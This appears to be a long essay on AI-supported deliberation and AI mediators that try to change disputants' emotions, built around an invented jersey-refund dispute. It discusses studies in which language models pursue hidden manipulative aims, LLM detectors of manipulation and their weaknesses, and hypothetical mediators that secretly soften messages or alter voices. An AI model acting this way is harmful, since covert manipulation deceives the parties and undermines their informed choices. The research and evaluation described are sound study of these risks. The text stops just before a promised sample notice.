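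*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which people argued either for or against their own position, with an AI partner or in a task without one. The researchers expected the AI partner to reduce hostile feeling whichever side people argued, but it made no detectable difference among those who argued against their own position (p = .68). Among those who argued for their own position, the AI seemed to reduce hostility a little, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .058). The AI changed people's positions only when they argued for their own side, so feelings and views followed a similar pattern in this experiment.

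### Deliberation tools outside the laboratory

Most tools that organisations have tried with real users work with information. On adhocracy+, an online participation platform, Behrendt and colleagues tested a tool that recommended other people's comments for users to read or answer. According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), it increased participation and improved users' opinion of the discussion without making them feel less autonomous. The same paper describes work by Konya and colleagues, who used language models to find points of agreement in large public dialogues and turn them into policy guidelines. The guidelines won strong support across party lines.

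*ArgumentBot* has the still narrower task of adding arguments that a discussion has left out. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that the bot broadened the range of arguments even when the researchers identified it as an AI. Disclosure does little to weaken the effect of supplying a missing argument, whereas in the empathy experiments, sympathy lost some of its effect when people knew that a machine had written it.

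In 2020 the United Nations envoy's office used similar technology during the war in Yemen. Hundreds of civil society representatives commented anonymously on a ceasefire, the peace process and humanitarian needs, and the UN's mediators used the answers to plan their approach. The technology helped the mediators understand what people wanted, while humans remained responsible for any work on the negotiators' feelings.

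People may still be reluctant to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed a representative sample of 1,850 Germans about what they call an "AI penalty". According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), people were less willing to join an AI-facilitated deliberation, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The survey asked about the idea of AI deliberation without showing respondents what such a system produces, so it can't predict how people would feel after using one. But it suggests that people who volunteer may be unusually comfortable with AI.

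### Who sees the words and who approves the change

In their own experiment, Shahid and colleagues tested another kind of writing assistant. They asked people in India and the United States to comment on Reddit threads about homophobia and Islamophobia, and let some of them ask a language model to make their comments more constructive. The table compares this design with the three earlier ones.

| | Who sees the original words | Who approves the change | Was emotion a target? | Did the effect last? |
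|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues) | The writer and the system | The group, by voting | No | Measured only straight afterwards |
| Chat assistant (Argyle and colleagues) | The writer and the system | The writer, for each message | Yes, feeling understood | No sign of it nearly three months later |
| Mediator in a public debate (Govers and colleagues) | Every reader | Nobody, because the mediator only adds comments | Mainly a by-product of trying to moderate opinions | Not established |
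| Comment assistant (Shahid and colleagues) | The writer and the system | The writer, who can also edit or reject it | Partly, through a more constructive tone | Not established |

Requiring the writer's approval answers one objection to softening the jersey buyer's message. If the mediator showed the buyer the new wording first, the buyer could put "liar" back before the seller read anything. Approval by vote protects people less, because a group member who loses the vote can still have the statement presented as their view. Under either design, the reader cannot tell what the writer first wanted to say.

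The last column matters more for politics than for a settlement, because a democracy needs mutual respect to last until the next argument. A jersey seller has to stay calm only long enough to consider an offer, though the seller may regret settling once the money has gone.

### What a polished statement leaves out

Suppose someone in a discussion of asylum policy writes, "My sister waited two years for a decision and nobody told her why. I'm still angry about it." The group's statement might say that the system should be quicker and explain its decisions better. Everybody can endorse that, including the person who wrote the comment, but the rest of the group hasn't learned about the sister. The comment was testimony, a first-hand account that the writer was asking other people to believe and respond to, and the group's statement has turned it into a recommendation.

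The method encourages this loss because a sentence about one person's sister is true for only one member of the group, and so fits awkwardly into a statement that five people have to adopt as their own. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues more broadly that the Habermas Machine optimises language but leaves out the trust, empathy and direct contact that democratic discussion depends on.

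Shahid and colleagues found that rewriting comments with a language model can distort opinions as well as remove feelings. In their experiments, the rewritten comments were more positive and less toxic, and people judged them more constructive. But the model often misrepresented views that weren't strongly for or against. Some writers noticed and changed its suggestions, which made the comments more negative again. GPT-4 was also 2.46 times as likely as human judges to prefer comments that balanced opposing views over comments that argued for a conclusion. A developer who used a model to decide what counts as constructive would therefore get more balance than people want.

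Other critics object to making agreement the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Palomo Hernández argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine's design contains assumptions about what deliberation is for, including in the choice of what to optimise, which data to train on and how to count votes. The same review cites Volpe, who points out that Habermas himself never said discussion should be steered towards consensus. In a letter to *Science*, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raise the separate concern that participants may have trusted the statements because an AI seemed objective, without understanding the design choices behind it.

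The designers, Tessler and colleagues, concede in their 2026 paper that a fully digital process may struggle to build trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that private mediation limits them further. They reply that privacy also has benefits, because people who don't have to face the group may be more open about their true feelings. A group statement can also record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and members can criticise, revise or reject it. The designers add that a cheap process can include many people who would otherwise have no say in a policy that affects them.

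The 2024 experiments also offer evidence that dissent survives. People with the minority view made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. This is a good answer to the worry that the system just flatters the majority. However, the researchers calculated these weights by placing each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree", so a statement could score perfectly and still leave out both the sister and the anger.

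The designers treat the need for trust and empathy as an open empirical question. They acknowledge that even a policy everyone supports in principle may fail in practice if the people involved don't trust each other. One remedy would be to publish the original opinions next to the group statement, with their writers' consent. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* calls for something similar, so that people can trace and contest how a system has represented them. *Beyond Moderation* describes another design, in which people vote on AI-written consensus statements during an online discussion, so the statements supplement the conversation.

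Some researchers would instead have AI deliberate on people's behalf. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives for this because reading, writing and returning to a discussion take time that most people don't have. The representatives might well find common ground, but unless people read the result, they would neither change their views nor come to understand their opponents.

### Why settling a claim is different

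In 2024, the Habermas Machine's designers listed contract agreements and conflict resolution among its possible uses. By 2026 they were more cautious, noting that trust and empathy may come first in conflict resolution, while political deliberation may mainly need an agreed text.

A participant gives up nothing by endorsing a statement about prisons, but the jersey buyer who accepts $50 gives up $25. The parties to a dispute also disagree about what one of them did, and a compromise between "you changed the website" and "I didn't" is no more likely to be true than either claim. They might both endorse a statement that online listings should be clear and still not know who should pay.

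Voting also doesn't help when there are only two voters. Suppose the choices are a full refund, half a refund or none. The buyer ranks them in that order and the seller ranks them in reverse, so every comparison ends in a tie. The simulated election can produce a winner only if the mediator adds an option that both sides like better, such as a full refund in return for the removal of the buyer's review. The mediator can look for that option by asking questions, without first changing anyone's mood unless the parties are too angry to answer.

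For this reason, the deliberation research supports trying to clarify views before inducing emotions. A mediator can ask about priorities, supply missing facts and propose trades, then see whether anger still prevents an agreement. This will be enough for some disputes about money, but it may not be enough for the buyer in Hale and Gratch's trial who was offered a full refund and left because the seller wouldn't admit the mistake. The buyer wanted the seller to say who had caused the confusion, and a sentence that an AI drafted for both of them to sign, such as "We regret the confusion over this order," would have to leave that out.

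## How to tell help from manipulation

A buyer may still be too angry to consider a proposed trade, even after the mediator has asked about priorities and supplied the missing facts. The mediator then has to decide whether to try to reduce the anger directly. Some ways of doing so help the buyer, but others are manipulation, meaning wrongful influence that neither reasons with people nor forces them. Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative, so a developer who adopts one definition will let an AI mediator do things that another rules out.

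A mediator who picks a tone for its effect has to justify the choice, even though any tone will have some effect. Greg Bond argued that all mediators manipulate because no move is neutral, but an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) counts against this kind of reasoning. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for the interview.

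### Five moves in the jersey dispute

In each of these invented cases, the mediator wants to change what someone feels so that the buyer and seller can settle.

- **Explained break:** The mediator writes to both parties, "Let's take ten minutes, because I think you'd both write something calmer."
- **Softened message:** The buyer writes, "You're a liar." The mediator delivers "The buyer is disappointed" and tells neither party that it changed the words.
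- **Praise:** The seller has offered $50 of the $75. In a caucus, the mediator says, "You've been really generous," hoping that a seller who feels generous will pay the rest.
- **Nephew:** With the buyer's permission, the mediator truthfully tells the seller that the jersey was for a terminally ill nephew. It wants the seller to feel sympathy and agree to a full refund.
- **Altered voice:** The parties are now talking by phone. Through a headset, the buyer hears their own voice sounding calmer than it is, as in the experiment with couples, and doesn't know that software has changed it.

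The easiest way to start is to treat the mediator as a person with ordinary beliefs and aims, then ask what changes if it is a machine.

### Influence that people don't notice

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. Persuasion appeals openly to someone's judgment, and coercion removes every acceptable option but one. In both cases the person knows why they acted. A manipulator influences people in ways they aren't aware of or don't understand.

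Susser and colleagues illustrate this with someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. One group of friends parades martinis in front of this person, who gives in. Susser and colleagues don't count this as manipulation, because the person can see what the friends are doing and take it into account. Other friends know that the person worries about gaining weight, and post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them. The person decides not to drink, and agrees that this is the better choice. These friends have still manipulated the person, because the decision seemed to be the person's own but followed the friends' plan.

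By this standard, the softened message and the altered voice are manipulation, but the explained break isn't. The praise is manipulation if the seller doesn't realise what it is for. Mentioning the nephew probably isn't, since most sellers would recognise an appeal to sympathy.

The best counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden are cases where the target can see it. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear". She can see that he is trying to make her feel guilty, but she feels guilty anyway and cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues answer that if she couldn't resist the guilt, her father coerced her, and if she could, she acted on a bad reason but the decision was hers.

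That answer is consistent, but it would excuse a lot in mediation. A seller who hears about the nephew eight times will notice, so the repetition would not count as manipulation. Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. The same sales trick would be manipulation when it fools a trusting customer but not when a suspicious one sees through it. Companies could then respond to complaints by telling customers to be more careful.

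### Influence that gets around reason

The dominant view, according to *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014), is broader. It holds that a manipulator intentionally "bypasses or subverts" someone's ability to reason.

On a strict reading, this covers only influences that work without the person thinking at all, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The altered voice nearly fits, because the buyer may grow calmer without considering any reason to be calm. But the strict reading leaves out guilt trips, flattery and nagging, which people usually think about a lot.

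On a broad reading, manipulation is any influence that works by something other than good reasons. This includes the praise, the appeal to sympathy and the softened message, which distorts the information the seller reasons from. But it also includes many things that seem harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples are graphic warnings about smoking, dressing up for an interview, and asking people to imagine being on the receiving end of what they plan to do. A mediator does the last of these by asking the seller, "What if it had been your nephew?"

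Emotions often seem to be responses to reasons. Sympathy for a dying child, for example, is a response to something real. If so, the definition needs a way to separate fair appeals to emotion from unfair ones, which was the original problem.

### Influence away from what the mediator thinks appropriate

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) distinguishes manipulation from help by comparing beliefs, desires and emotions to levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what people think they have most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation and direct attention to what matters in it. On this account, manipulation is an attempt to move someone's levers away from the settings that the manipulator thinks are ideal for that person. Like lying, it depends on what the person doing it believes, not on what is true.

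In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic. Paul dislikes her, so he tries to make Peter angry with her when only sadness is appropriate. In another, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It's Gretel's turn, but Hansel sulks so that she will give his preference more weight than it deserves. Hansel is manipulating Gretel even though she believes nothing false. By contrast, a speaker who vividly describes starving children isn't manipulating a listener if the speaker sincerely thinks the listener gives the children's suffering too little weight.

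Mentioning the nephew could resemble either the sulking or the description of the children. It's acceptable if the mediator thinks the seller has overlooked something that should matter, but manipulative if the mediator thinks the refund should depend only on what the website said and brings up the nephew because that works. The praise is manipulative if the mediator doesn't think $50 was generous. The softened message is manipulative because the mediator knows it will give the seller a false belief about the buyer. The altered voice also creates a false belief, even if the mediator sincerely thinks the buyer ought to be calmer.

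The best counterexample is a sincere person with terrible judgment. Noggle accepts that a racist who stirs up racial fears isn't acting manipulatively if the racist believes those fears are appropriate, though the act may be even worse than manipulation. In mediation, someone who sincerely thought no customer should be angry about $75 could play on customers' feelings without manipulating them, as long as they avoided deception. The friends who posted the articles about calories would also escape criticism, because they moved the drinker towards a better choice.

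In 2025 Noggle proposed a wider "Mistake Account", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. On this account, manipulation works by getting people to make a mistake, and giving in against their own better judgment counts as a mistake. This covers a seller who pays the refund at the tenth mention of the nephew while still thinking it is undeserved.

### Influence that doesn't care about reasons

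Klenk asks whether the manipulator cares about giving people reasons. A mediator acts manipulatively if two things are true:

- The mediator uses some method to get a person to do, think or feel something.
- The mediator disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A car dealer may believe that a car suits a customer and still use flattery because flattery sells cars. The dealer cares whether the customer has reasons to buy, but not whether flattery helps the customer see them. Klenk argues that this indifference is enough to make the flattery manipulative.

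The explained break passes this test because the mediator gives the parties a reason for it. The altered voice reveals no reasons, and the softened message hides one, since the accusation of lying is the buyer's reason for wanting an apology. The praise fails if the mediator chose it only because it works. Mentioning the nephew passes only if the mediator would have done so even if he had no bearing on the refund.

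This definition covers a lot of innocent behaviour. Klenk accepts that parents often manipulate young children, who can't yet follow the reasons, and suspects that this is often permissible. A mediator who speaks softly to a frightened party might count as manipulative too. So on Klenk's account, a mediator who acted manipulatively hasn't necessarily done anything wrong.

One-sided honesty is a harder counterexample. Suppose the mediator gives the seller a dozen true and relevant reasons to pay, but deliberately omits that the website's terms probably favour the seller. The mediator has taken care to reveal reasons for doing what it wants, so it seems to pass Klenk's test, yet it has misled the seller. Noggle's account handles this case better because it counts deliberately omitting relevant facts as manipulative. This gap in Klenk's test matters for AI because Hackenburg and colleagues found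 that the number of factual claims an AI made was closely correlated with how persuasive it was.

### Where the accounts disagree

The table shows whether each move counts as manipulation.

| Move | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Noggle (1996) | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained break | No | No | No | No |
| Softened message | Yes | Only on the broad reading | Yes | Yes |
| Praise | Yes, unless the seller sees through it | Only on the broad reading | Yes, if the mediator thinks it undeserved | Yes, if the mediator chose it only because it works |
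| Nephew | No, if the purpose is obvious | Only on the broad reading | Yes, if the mediator thinks he is irrelevant | Yes, if the mediator would mention him whether or not he was relevant |
| Altered voice | Yes | Yes | Yes, because it creates a false belief | Yes |

A developer could safely allow the explained break and forbid the altered voice without choosing a definition of manipulation. The secretly softened message counts as manipulation unless "bypassing reason" is read strictly, and it would also fail Coben and Love's test for mediators. The praise and nephew examples are harder to judge, because the same sentence can be manipulative from one mediator and not from another, and the transcript wouldn't show the difference.

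Most philosophers think that other considerations can sometimes justify a manipulative move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Small disputes, such as one over a $75 jersey, rarely involve such emergencies.

Barnhill suggests that in practice it's often more useful to identify the feature that makes people suspicious and ask whether it is a problem. When a mediator changes people's emotions, one such feature is a mismatch between the emotion and the facts.

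### Unfounded fear and justified anger

An emotion is fitting if it represents its object accurately. Fear is fitting if the danger is real, and Srinivasan's apt anger is fitting because it responds in proportion to a real wrong. In a 2000 paper that Yao discusses, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned philosophers not to confuse whether an emotion is fitting with whether it is morally right to feel. Envy can be fitting if a rival has something good that the envious person lacks, even if it's wrong to be envious. D'Arms and Jacobson use the term "moralistic fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it.

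Mediators would make a similar mistake if they concluded that the buyer's anger was unfounded just because it was getting in the way of a settlement.

Suppose the buyer is afraid that the website will ban them because the seller's review calls them a fraud. If the website doesn't ban customers over a single review, the mediator can show the buyer the rule. The fear then fades because the buyer learns that the belief behind it was false. The buyer now understands the situation better and can check the rule themselves.

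Now suppose saved copies of the page prove the seller removed Bryant's name after the sale. The buyer's anger fits the facts, so more information won't dispel it. A mediator who soothes the buyer anyway has to make the wrong seem smaller or turn the buyer's attention away from it. Either would give the buyer a less accurate picture of what happened while they are deciding how much to accept.

There are still good ways to calm justified anger. The seller can apologise and pay, which changes what the buyer is angry about. The buyer may be tired of being angry and want help. If the anger is justified but out of proportion, as when a buyer wants to ruin the seller's business over one jersey, the mediator can ask whether that response matches the loss. Correcting a mistake is enough to calm an unfounded fear, but calming justified anger requires the seller to behave better or the buyer to be willing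 to let the anger go.

In the original scenario, nobody can tell what the website showed. A mediator that soothes only the buyer acts as if the seller's story were true. It could instead tell the buyer, "If they changed the page after you paid, you'd have good reason to be angry. Is there a way to find out?"

### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Noggle's test depends on what the mediator believes and Klenk's on what it disregards, but a language model may not have beliefs or concerns in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a simpler system, an algorithm that tries different versions of a website and keeps those that sell more. The algorithm could end up using tricks that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them.

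Philosophers have offered several answers to whether an algorithm can manipulate people without intending to. One could hold that manipulation requires no intention, or that it does and so an algorithm can't manipulate anyone. Some writers take a middle position, that technology manipulates only in a looser sense or has a "manipulation-like" influence. Klenk asks whether the system operates in a way that shows any concern for how it influences people. Another option is to call the system manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation.

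People can also manipulate without consciously intending to. Kate Manne describes a woman named Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who don't pay her enough attention. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron argues that it's enough for manipulation to want a result and be reckless about how one gets it.

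A developer who trains a mediator only on its settlement rate can fairly be called reckless, because the training rewards any message that leads to settlement, whether or not it gave anyone a reason to settle. This is close to what Klenk means by disregarding reasons, and we can say so without knowing what the model intends, or whether it intends anything.

An evaluator could base an experiment on Klenk's idea, using two versions of the dispute. In one, the jersey is a present for the sick nephew. In the other, the buyer wanted it for themselves and happens to mention that a nephew is ill. If the mediator brings up the nephew just as often in both versions before asking the seller for money, it's probably doing so because it works, regardless of whether the nephew is relevant.

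Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, warns that relying on such systems may make it unclear how to divide responsibility among their developers, the organisations that deploy them, and their users. In mediation, a reasonable starting point is to hold people responsible for what they could have changed and had reason to know about. The developer would be responsible for what the training rewarded and for obvious tests it didn't run. The operator would be responsible for its instructions and for failing to correct any habit visible in its records. A human reviewer would share responsibility for the messages they approve.

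The seller who gives in isn't to blame for failing to spot the tactic. Klenk points out that someone can pursue a good end by manipulative means, so an operator who sincerely wants the buyer to feel better would still have to justify secretly altering the buyer's voice.

### Five checks and what they miss

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever someone tries to undermine another person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs if the attempt works and the person ends up worse off. Evaluators of AI mediators need to check for both.

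**Does the emotion fit the facts?** The evaluator lists what both parties accept and what the documents show, then asks which feeling each of the mediator's messages encourages and whether the facts support it. Calling the seller "really generous" for offering two-thirds of a disputed refund looks doubtful. The evaluator can't answer the question when the emotion depends on a disputed fact. The check also misses cases where the emotion fits the facts but the mediator uses it unfairly. For example, sympathy for the nephew fits the facts, but it may have no bearing on who owes what.

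**Would the party endorse the move once told?** After the session, the evaluator could show the seller the praise and explain, "The mediator said this because it expected you to offer more." The evaluator should ask about the method separately from the deal, because people who did well may forgive almost any method. The drinker in the martini example could be glad to have stayed sober and still resent the friends' plan. The check doesn't work if explaining a move would reveal what the other side said in confidence. Approval afterward also doesn't count as prior consent.

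An evaluator can test whether a mediator treats both sides alike by repeating the same dispute with different hardships. In half of the runs the buyer has a dying nephew, and in the other half the seller has a sick child and a failing shop. A neutral mediator should mention the two hardships about equally often and ask for similar concessions afterwards. But a mediator that manipulates both sides equally would also pass. So would one that praises everybody, even though the praise would sway a first-time buyer more than a firm that has learned to ignore it over hundreds of cases.

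**Does the effect persist when the tactics are disclosed?** Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people ask a language model for advice while the model pursued a harmful hidden aim. For some of them, the interface labelled the manipulative tactics in the model's messages, highlighted the wording and explained the hidden incentive. Beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's aim among people who saw these disclosures than among those who did not.

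An operator could run a similar test by telling half of the parties why the mediator was about to praise them. If the praise stopped producing concessions from those parties, its effect probably depended on people not knowing its purpose. The explained break should pass this test, because the parties already know the reason for it.

The check can also be wrong. Everyone in Smith and colleagues' experiment had a manipulative adviser, so the result doesn't show whether similar warnings would also put people off honest advice. Rubin and colleagues found that even harmless sympathy is less effective when people think it came from an AI. But guilt trips often work even on people who know they are being guilt-tripped. Smith and colleagues also cite research in which disclosure backfired, for example by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted.

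People may also ignore the disclosure. In 12 interviews about an early version of the interface, participants rarely used a detailed side panel and preferred short labels under the messages. If an effect persists despite a long notice about the mediator's methods, it may be because nobody read the notice.

**Does the party regret the deal later?** The evaluator can ask a few weeks afterwards. Some people regret any settlement, so the evaluator should compare parties whose emotions the mediator tried to change with similar parties whose emotions it didn't. This check misses people who never find out what happened, such as a seller who read only the softened message and may remain content. It can also produce false alarms, because a seller who paid a fair refund may regret it when business turns bad.

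The secretly softened message could pass several of these checks if the mediator softened both sides' messages and everyone liked the deal. The simplest way to detect the softening is to compare what the buyer wrote with what the seller read.

### What automated detectors can find

Nobody can read 100,000 disputes a year, so an operator would probably have a language model search them for manipulation. Researchers have tested such detectors mainly on chatbots that advise or persuade people, not on AI mediators.

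Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments in which 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered public policies, investments or food supplements. Some talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which tried to steer them, and the others read cards with one-sided information. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one condition, and in another they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

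A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses from the version with manipulative instructions and in 8.8% of the other version's. Both versions influenced people's views on policy more than the cards did, but their influence did not differ significantly. A count of tactics therefore shows how often a model tries to manipulate people, but is a poor guide to how much it influences them. Results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so an operator should test its mediator in each country where people use it.

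That list of tactics fits the jersey dispute poorly. It includes nothing like the praise, the softened message or the altered voice. A detector using it might also flag the truthful remark about the nephew as an appeal to guilt. Smith and colleagues used a list of 17 tactics that includes flattery, so their detector might catch the praise. Neither list would help with "The buyer is disappointed", because it looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the original message.

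People and language models are much better at spotting blatant manipulation than at judging degrees of it. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained people rated the manipulation in 17 conversations from 1 to 5 and agreed on only six. A language model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.57. But both the people and the model separated the deliberately manipulative chatbots from the others almost perfectly. A mediator that mentions a sick nephew twice falls in the middle of the scale, where even trained people often disagree.

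Researchers can't fully avoid this problem by scripting the manipulation themselves. *AI Watchdog* (2026) scheduled the turns in which a chatbot would use a manipulative tactic. Human coders found the intended tactic in 88% of those turns, and found a tactic in 2% of the turns that should have been neutral. An evaluator who scored a detector against the script would therefore sometimes mark correct answers wrong.

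Factual questions seem easier to automate. In a sales task in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), a classifier labelled responses as accurate, misleading or false, and agreed with the researchers on all 30 examples they checked by hand. With so few examples, its true error rate could be as high as about 10%. Another classifier, which judged how favourable a committee's discussion was, agreed with people only 76.9% of the time, and the researchers stopped using it.

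Simulated users make testing cheaper but less realistic. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models in long conversations in which GPT-4o played the human user and also judged the results. A developer can use such a test to compare models before choosing one, but it doesn't measure how they affect real people's feelings or decisions. Akbulut and colleagues found manipulative tactics more often in simulated conversations than in real ones, so rates from simulations may not hold in real disputes.

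An operator could therefore use software to check whether the mediator reported each party's words accurately, invented any regret, or mentioned one side's hardships more often than the other's. People would still have to judge whether mentioning the nephew once was fair and mentioning him a fourth time was too much. Those people should include the sellers who received the messages.

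## Whether the parties can consent, and what the rules require

Some techniques that would be manipulative in secret are acceptable if the person has agreed to them. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which explain the EU's main law on AI, give the example of language-learning software that uses subliminal stimuli, which are too faint or brief to notice. The Commission doesn't regard this as manipulation if learners know how the software works and freely choose it. By the same reasoning, the jersey buyer could ask for a headset that makes their own voice sound calmer, but a mediator who secretly altered the voice would be manipulating them.

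A party's consent is valid only if they know what they are agreeing to and could have refused. Both conditions may be difficult to meet when the mediator is an AI.

### What a party would need to know

To agree to a deliberate change in their emotions, the buyer would need to know that the mediator is an AI, that it estimates what the parties feel, that it tries to change those feelings, what its goal is, and who chose that goal. A label such as "This chat uses AI" gives the buyer very little of this information.

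Any of these facts could change the buyer's answer. A buyer may be happy to use an AI mediator but not want it to score their anger. They may accept the scoring, perhaps so that a human supervisor knows when to step in, but not want soothing messages. They might welcome soothing messages that help them think, but refuse the same messages if they were meant to close the case quickly or if the shop had written the mediator's instructions.

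The operator can explain the instructions it gave the mediator, but it can't disclose a habit from the mediator's training that it doesn't know about. It can still test the mediator and publish what happens to people who use it. If buyers who receive calming messages accept $5 less on average than other buyers, that figure is more useful to a new buyer than a statement of the operator's good intentions. If the operator worries that buyers who knew the figure would refuse the messages, that is a good reason to tell them.

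### Agreeing once, being told each time, or choosing the aims

The simplest approach is to ask for consent once, before the mediation starts, when the parties are probably calmer than they will be later and haven't yet spent hours on the process. But the buyer has to agree to something vague, such as "The mediator may help you manage strong feelings," which could mean a ten-minute break or a fourth mention of a dying child.

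The buyer may also change their mind. Suppose they agree at the start that the mediator may hold back any furious message for five minutes. An hour later they write one and want the seller to see it immediately. The buyer was calmer when they agreed to the delay, but they didn't yet know what message it would hold back. Gamblers sometimes bind themselves in advance by asking a casino to turn them away. A mediator has a weaker claim to enforce such a promise, because it has no authority over the parties and they can leave whenever they like. The AFCC's *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025), from an international association of family-court professionals, require mediators to tell participants that they may withdraw at any time. The mediator could therefore remind the buyer of the earlier agreement, then send the message if the buyer still insists.

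Consent is less vague if the mediator gives notice of each attempt to change a party's emotions, but the notice has to come before the attempt. If the mediator describes the nephew's illness and then adds, "I mentioned this because it may make you more willing to pay", the seller has already felt the sympathy. The seller also needs a way to refuse, which notice alone doesn't provide.

A notice at every intervention would be tiresome, since Hale and Gratch's mediator stepped in about seven times per dispute. Smith and colleagues also found that people rarely used a detailed panel explaining an AI's tactics. An operator would do better to notify parties only of moves they might reasonably refuse, such as an appeal to sympathy, than to explain every polite phrase.

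A third approach is to let the parties choose the aims. Before the chat, each could pick from a short list:

- Propose terms, but don't comment on my feelings.
- Suggest a break if I seem angry.
- Help me understand why the other person is upset.
- Show me the other person's messages exactly as written.

The parties' choices may conflict. The buyer may want the seller to read the word "liar", while the seller would rather not read insults. One workable rule is that each party decides whether the mediator may try to influence their own feelings. The seller could choose to read a milder version, marked as edited, with the original available. The mediator would tell the buyer that the seller was reading edited messages. Under this rule, the buyer couldn't ask the mediator to make the seller feel guilty.

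Choosing these settings well takes experience. A firm that has handled hundreds of refund cases will switch off appeals to sympathy, while many first-time buyers will keep the default settings. The mediator could then use sympathy to get concessions from the buyer but not from the firm. To prevent this, it could apply the stricter of the two parties' choices to both sides whenever a move might affect the terms. The operator would also need a good reason for its default settings, because they determine how the mediator treats everyone who doesn't change them.

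An operator can combine these approaches by asking for general consent at the start, offering a few settings, and giving notice before the moves people are most likely to object to.

### Where saying no is difficult

The Virginia courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* (July 2026) tells mediators to disclose the technology they use, obtain every party's informed consent, and let people opt out of mediation if any technology makes them uncomfortable. If a judge has ordered the mediation, opting out of it is a drastic way to avoid an AI, and the party may fear that the judge will think them uncooperative.

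The Virginia guidance also advises mediators not to use a technology that makes any party uncomfortable. This protects people better, because a party can refuse the tool and continue the mediation without it. But when the AI is the mediator, a party who refuses it has to find a human one. For consent to be meaningful, the court would have to offer a human mediator without extra cost or a long delay, and the judge shouldn't learn who asked for one. The AFCC's standards strongly recommend, but don't require, that a mediator explain the available alternatives before asking for consent to a technology.

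A party who can't avoid mediation can still refuse particular techniques. In court-ordered cases, settings and notices may therefore protect parties more than the consent form they sign at the start.

Refusing is harder at work. Suppose an employee and a supervisor use an AI mediator that their employer chose and pays for. If the employee refuses to let it score their anger, they may seem to be hiding something. If they agree, they may wonder whether the scores will reach the personnel department. Letting the employee choose the mediator's aims won't help much if they think the company expects them to choose "help me stay calm".

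The operator could reduce the pressure by keeping emotion scores and private messages from the employer. The European Commission's guidelines similarly allow a call centre to use emotion recognition for staff training, but only if the results don't reach the people responsible for personnel decisions and don't affect the working relationship. Employees' representatives could also negotiate the mediator's aims in advance, since they can refuse a proposal more safely than a single employee can on the day of the dispute.

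A party without a lawyer may be free to refuse but not understand what the notice means. The AFCC strongly recommends that mediators tell such people to get independent legal advice. It also says that mediators should offer everyone time to reflect before signing. Time to reflect is especially useful when a mediator changes people's moods, because moods usually pass. A buyer who accepted $50 at night because they felt friendly could reconsider in the morning. However, either side might also use the delay to back out of a good deal.

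Domestic abuse is the hardest case for any form of consent. The AFCC requires a mediator to screen each person separately for abuse before asking them to agree to mediate, and to keep watching for it afterwards. It also bars mediators without specific training in domestic abuse from taking on a mediation. An AI mediator working by text can't see whether a violent partner is sitting next to the person who clicks "I agree", and it might mistake fear for calm. A trained human should screen these cases before an AI mediator gets involved.

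### A sample notice

*Prompt Engineering for Mediators* (2026), a guide the Singapore Mediation Centre wrote with Microsoft, includes a statement mediators can give to parties. In it, the mediator says they will use AI for tasks such as summarising documents and suggesting options, will protect confidentiality, and will assess the results independently. A sample clause in Slaw's June 2026 column makes similar promises and invites participants to raise concerns, but neither the statement nor the clause mentions feelings.

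An AI mediator that tried to calm the jersey buyer would need a different notice. The company and test result in this example are invented:

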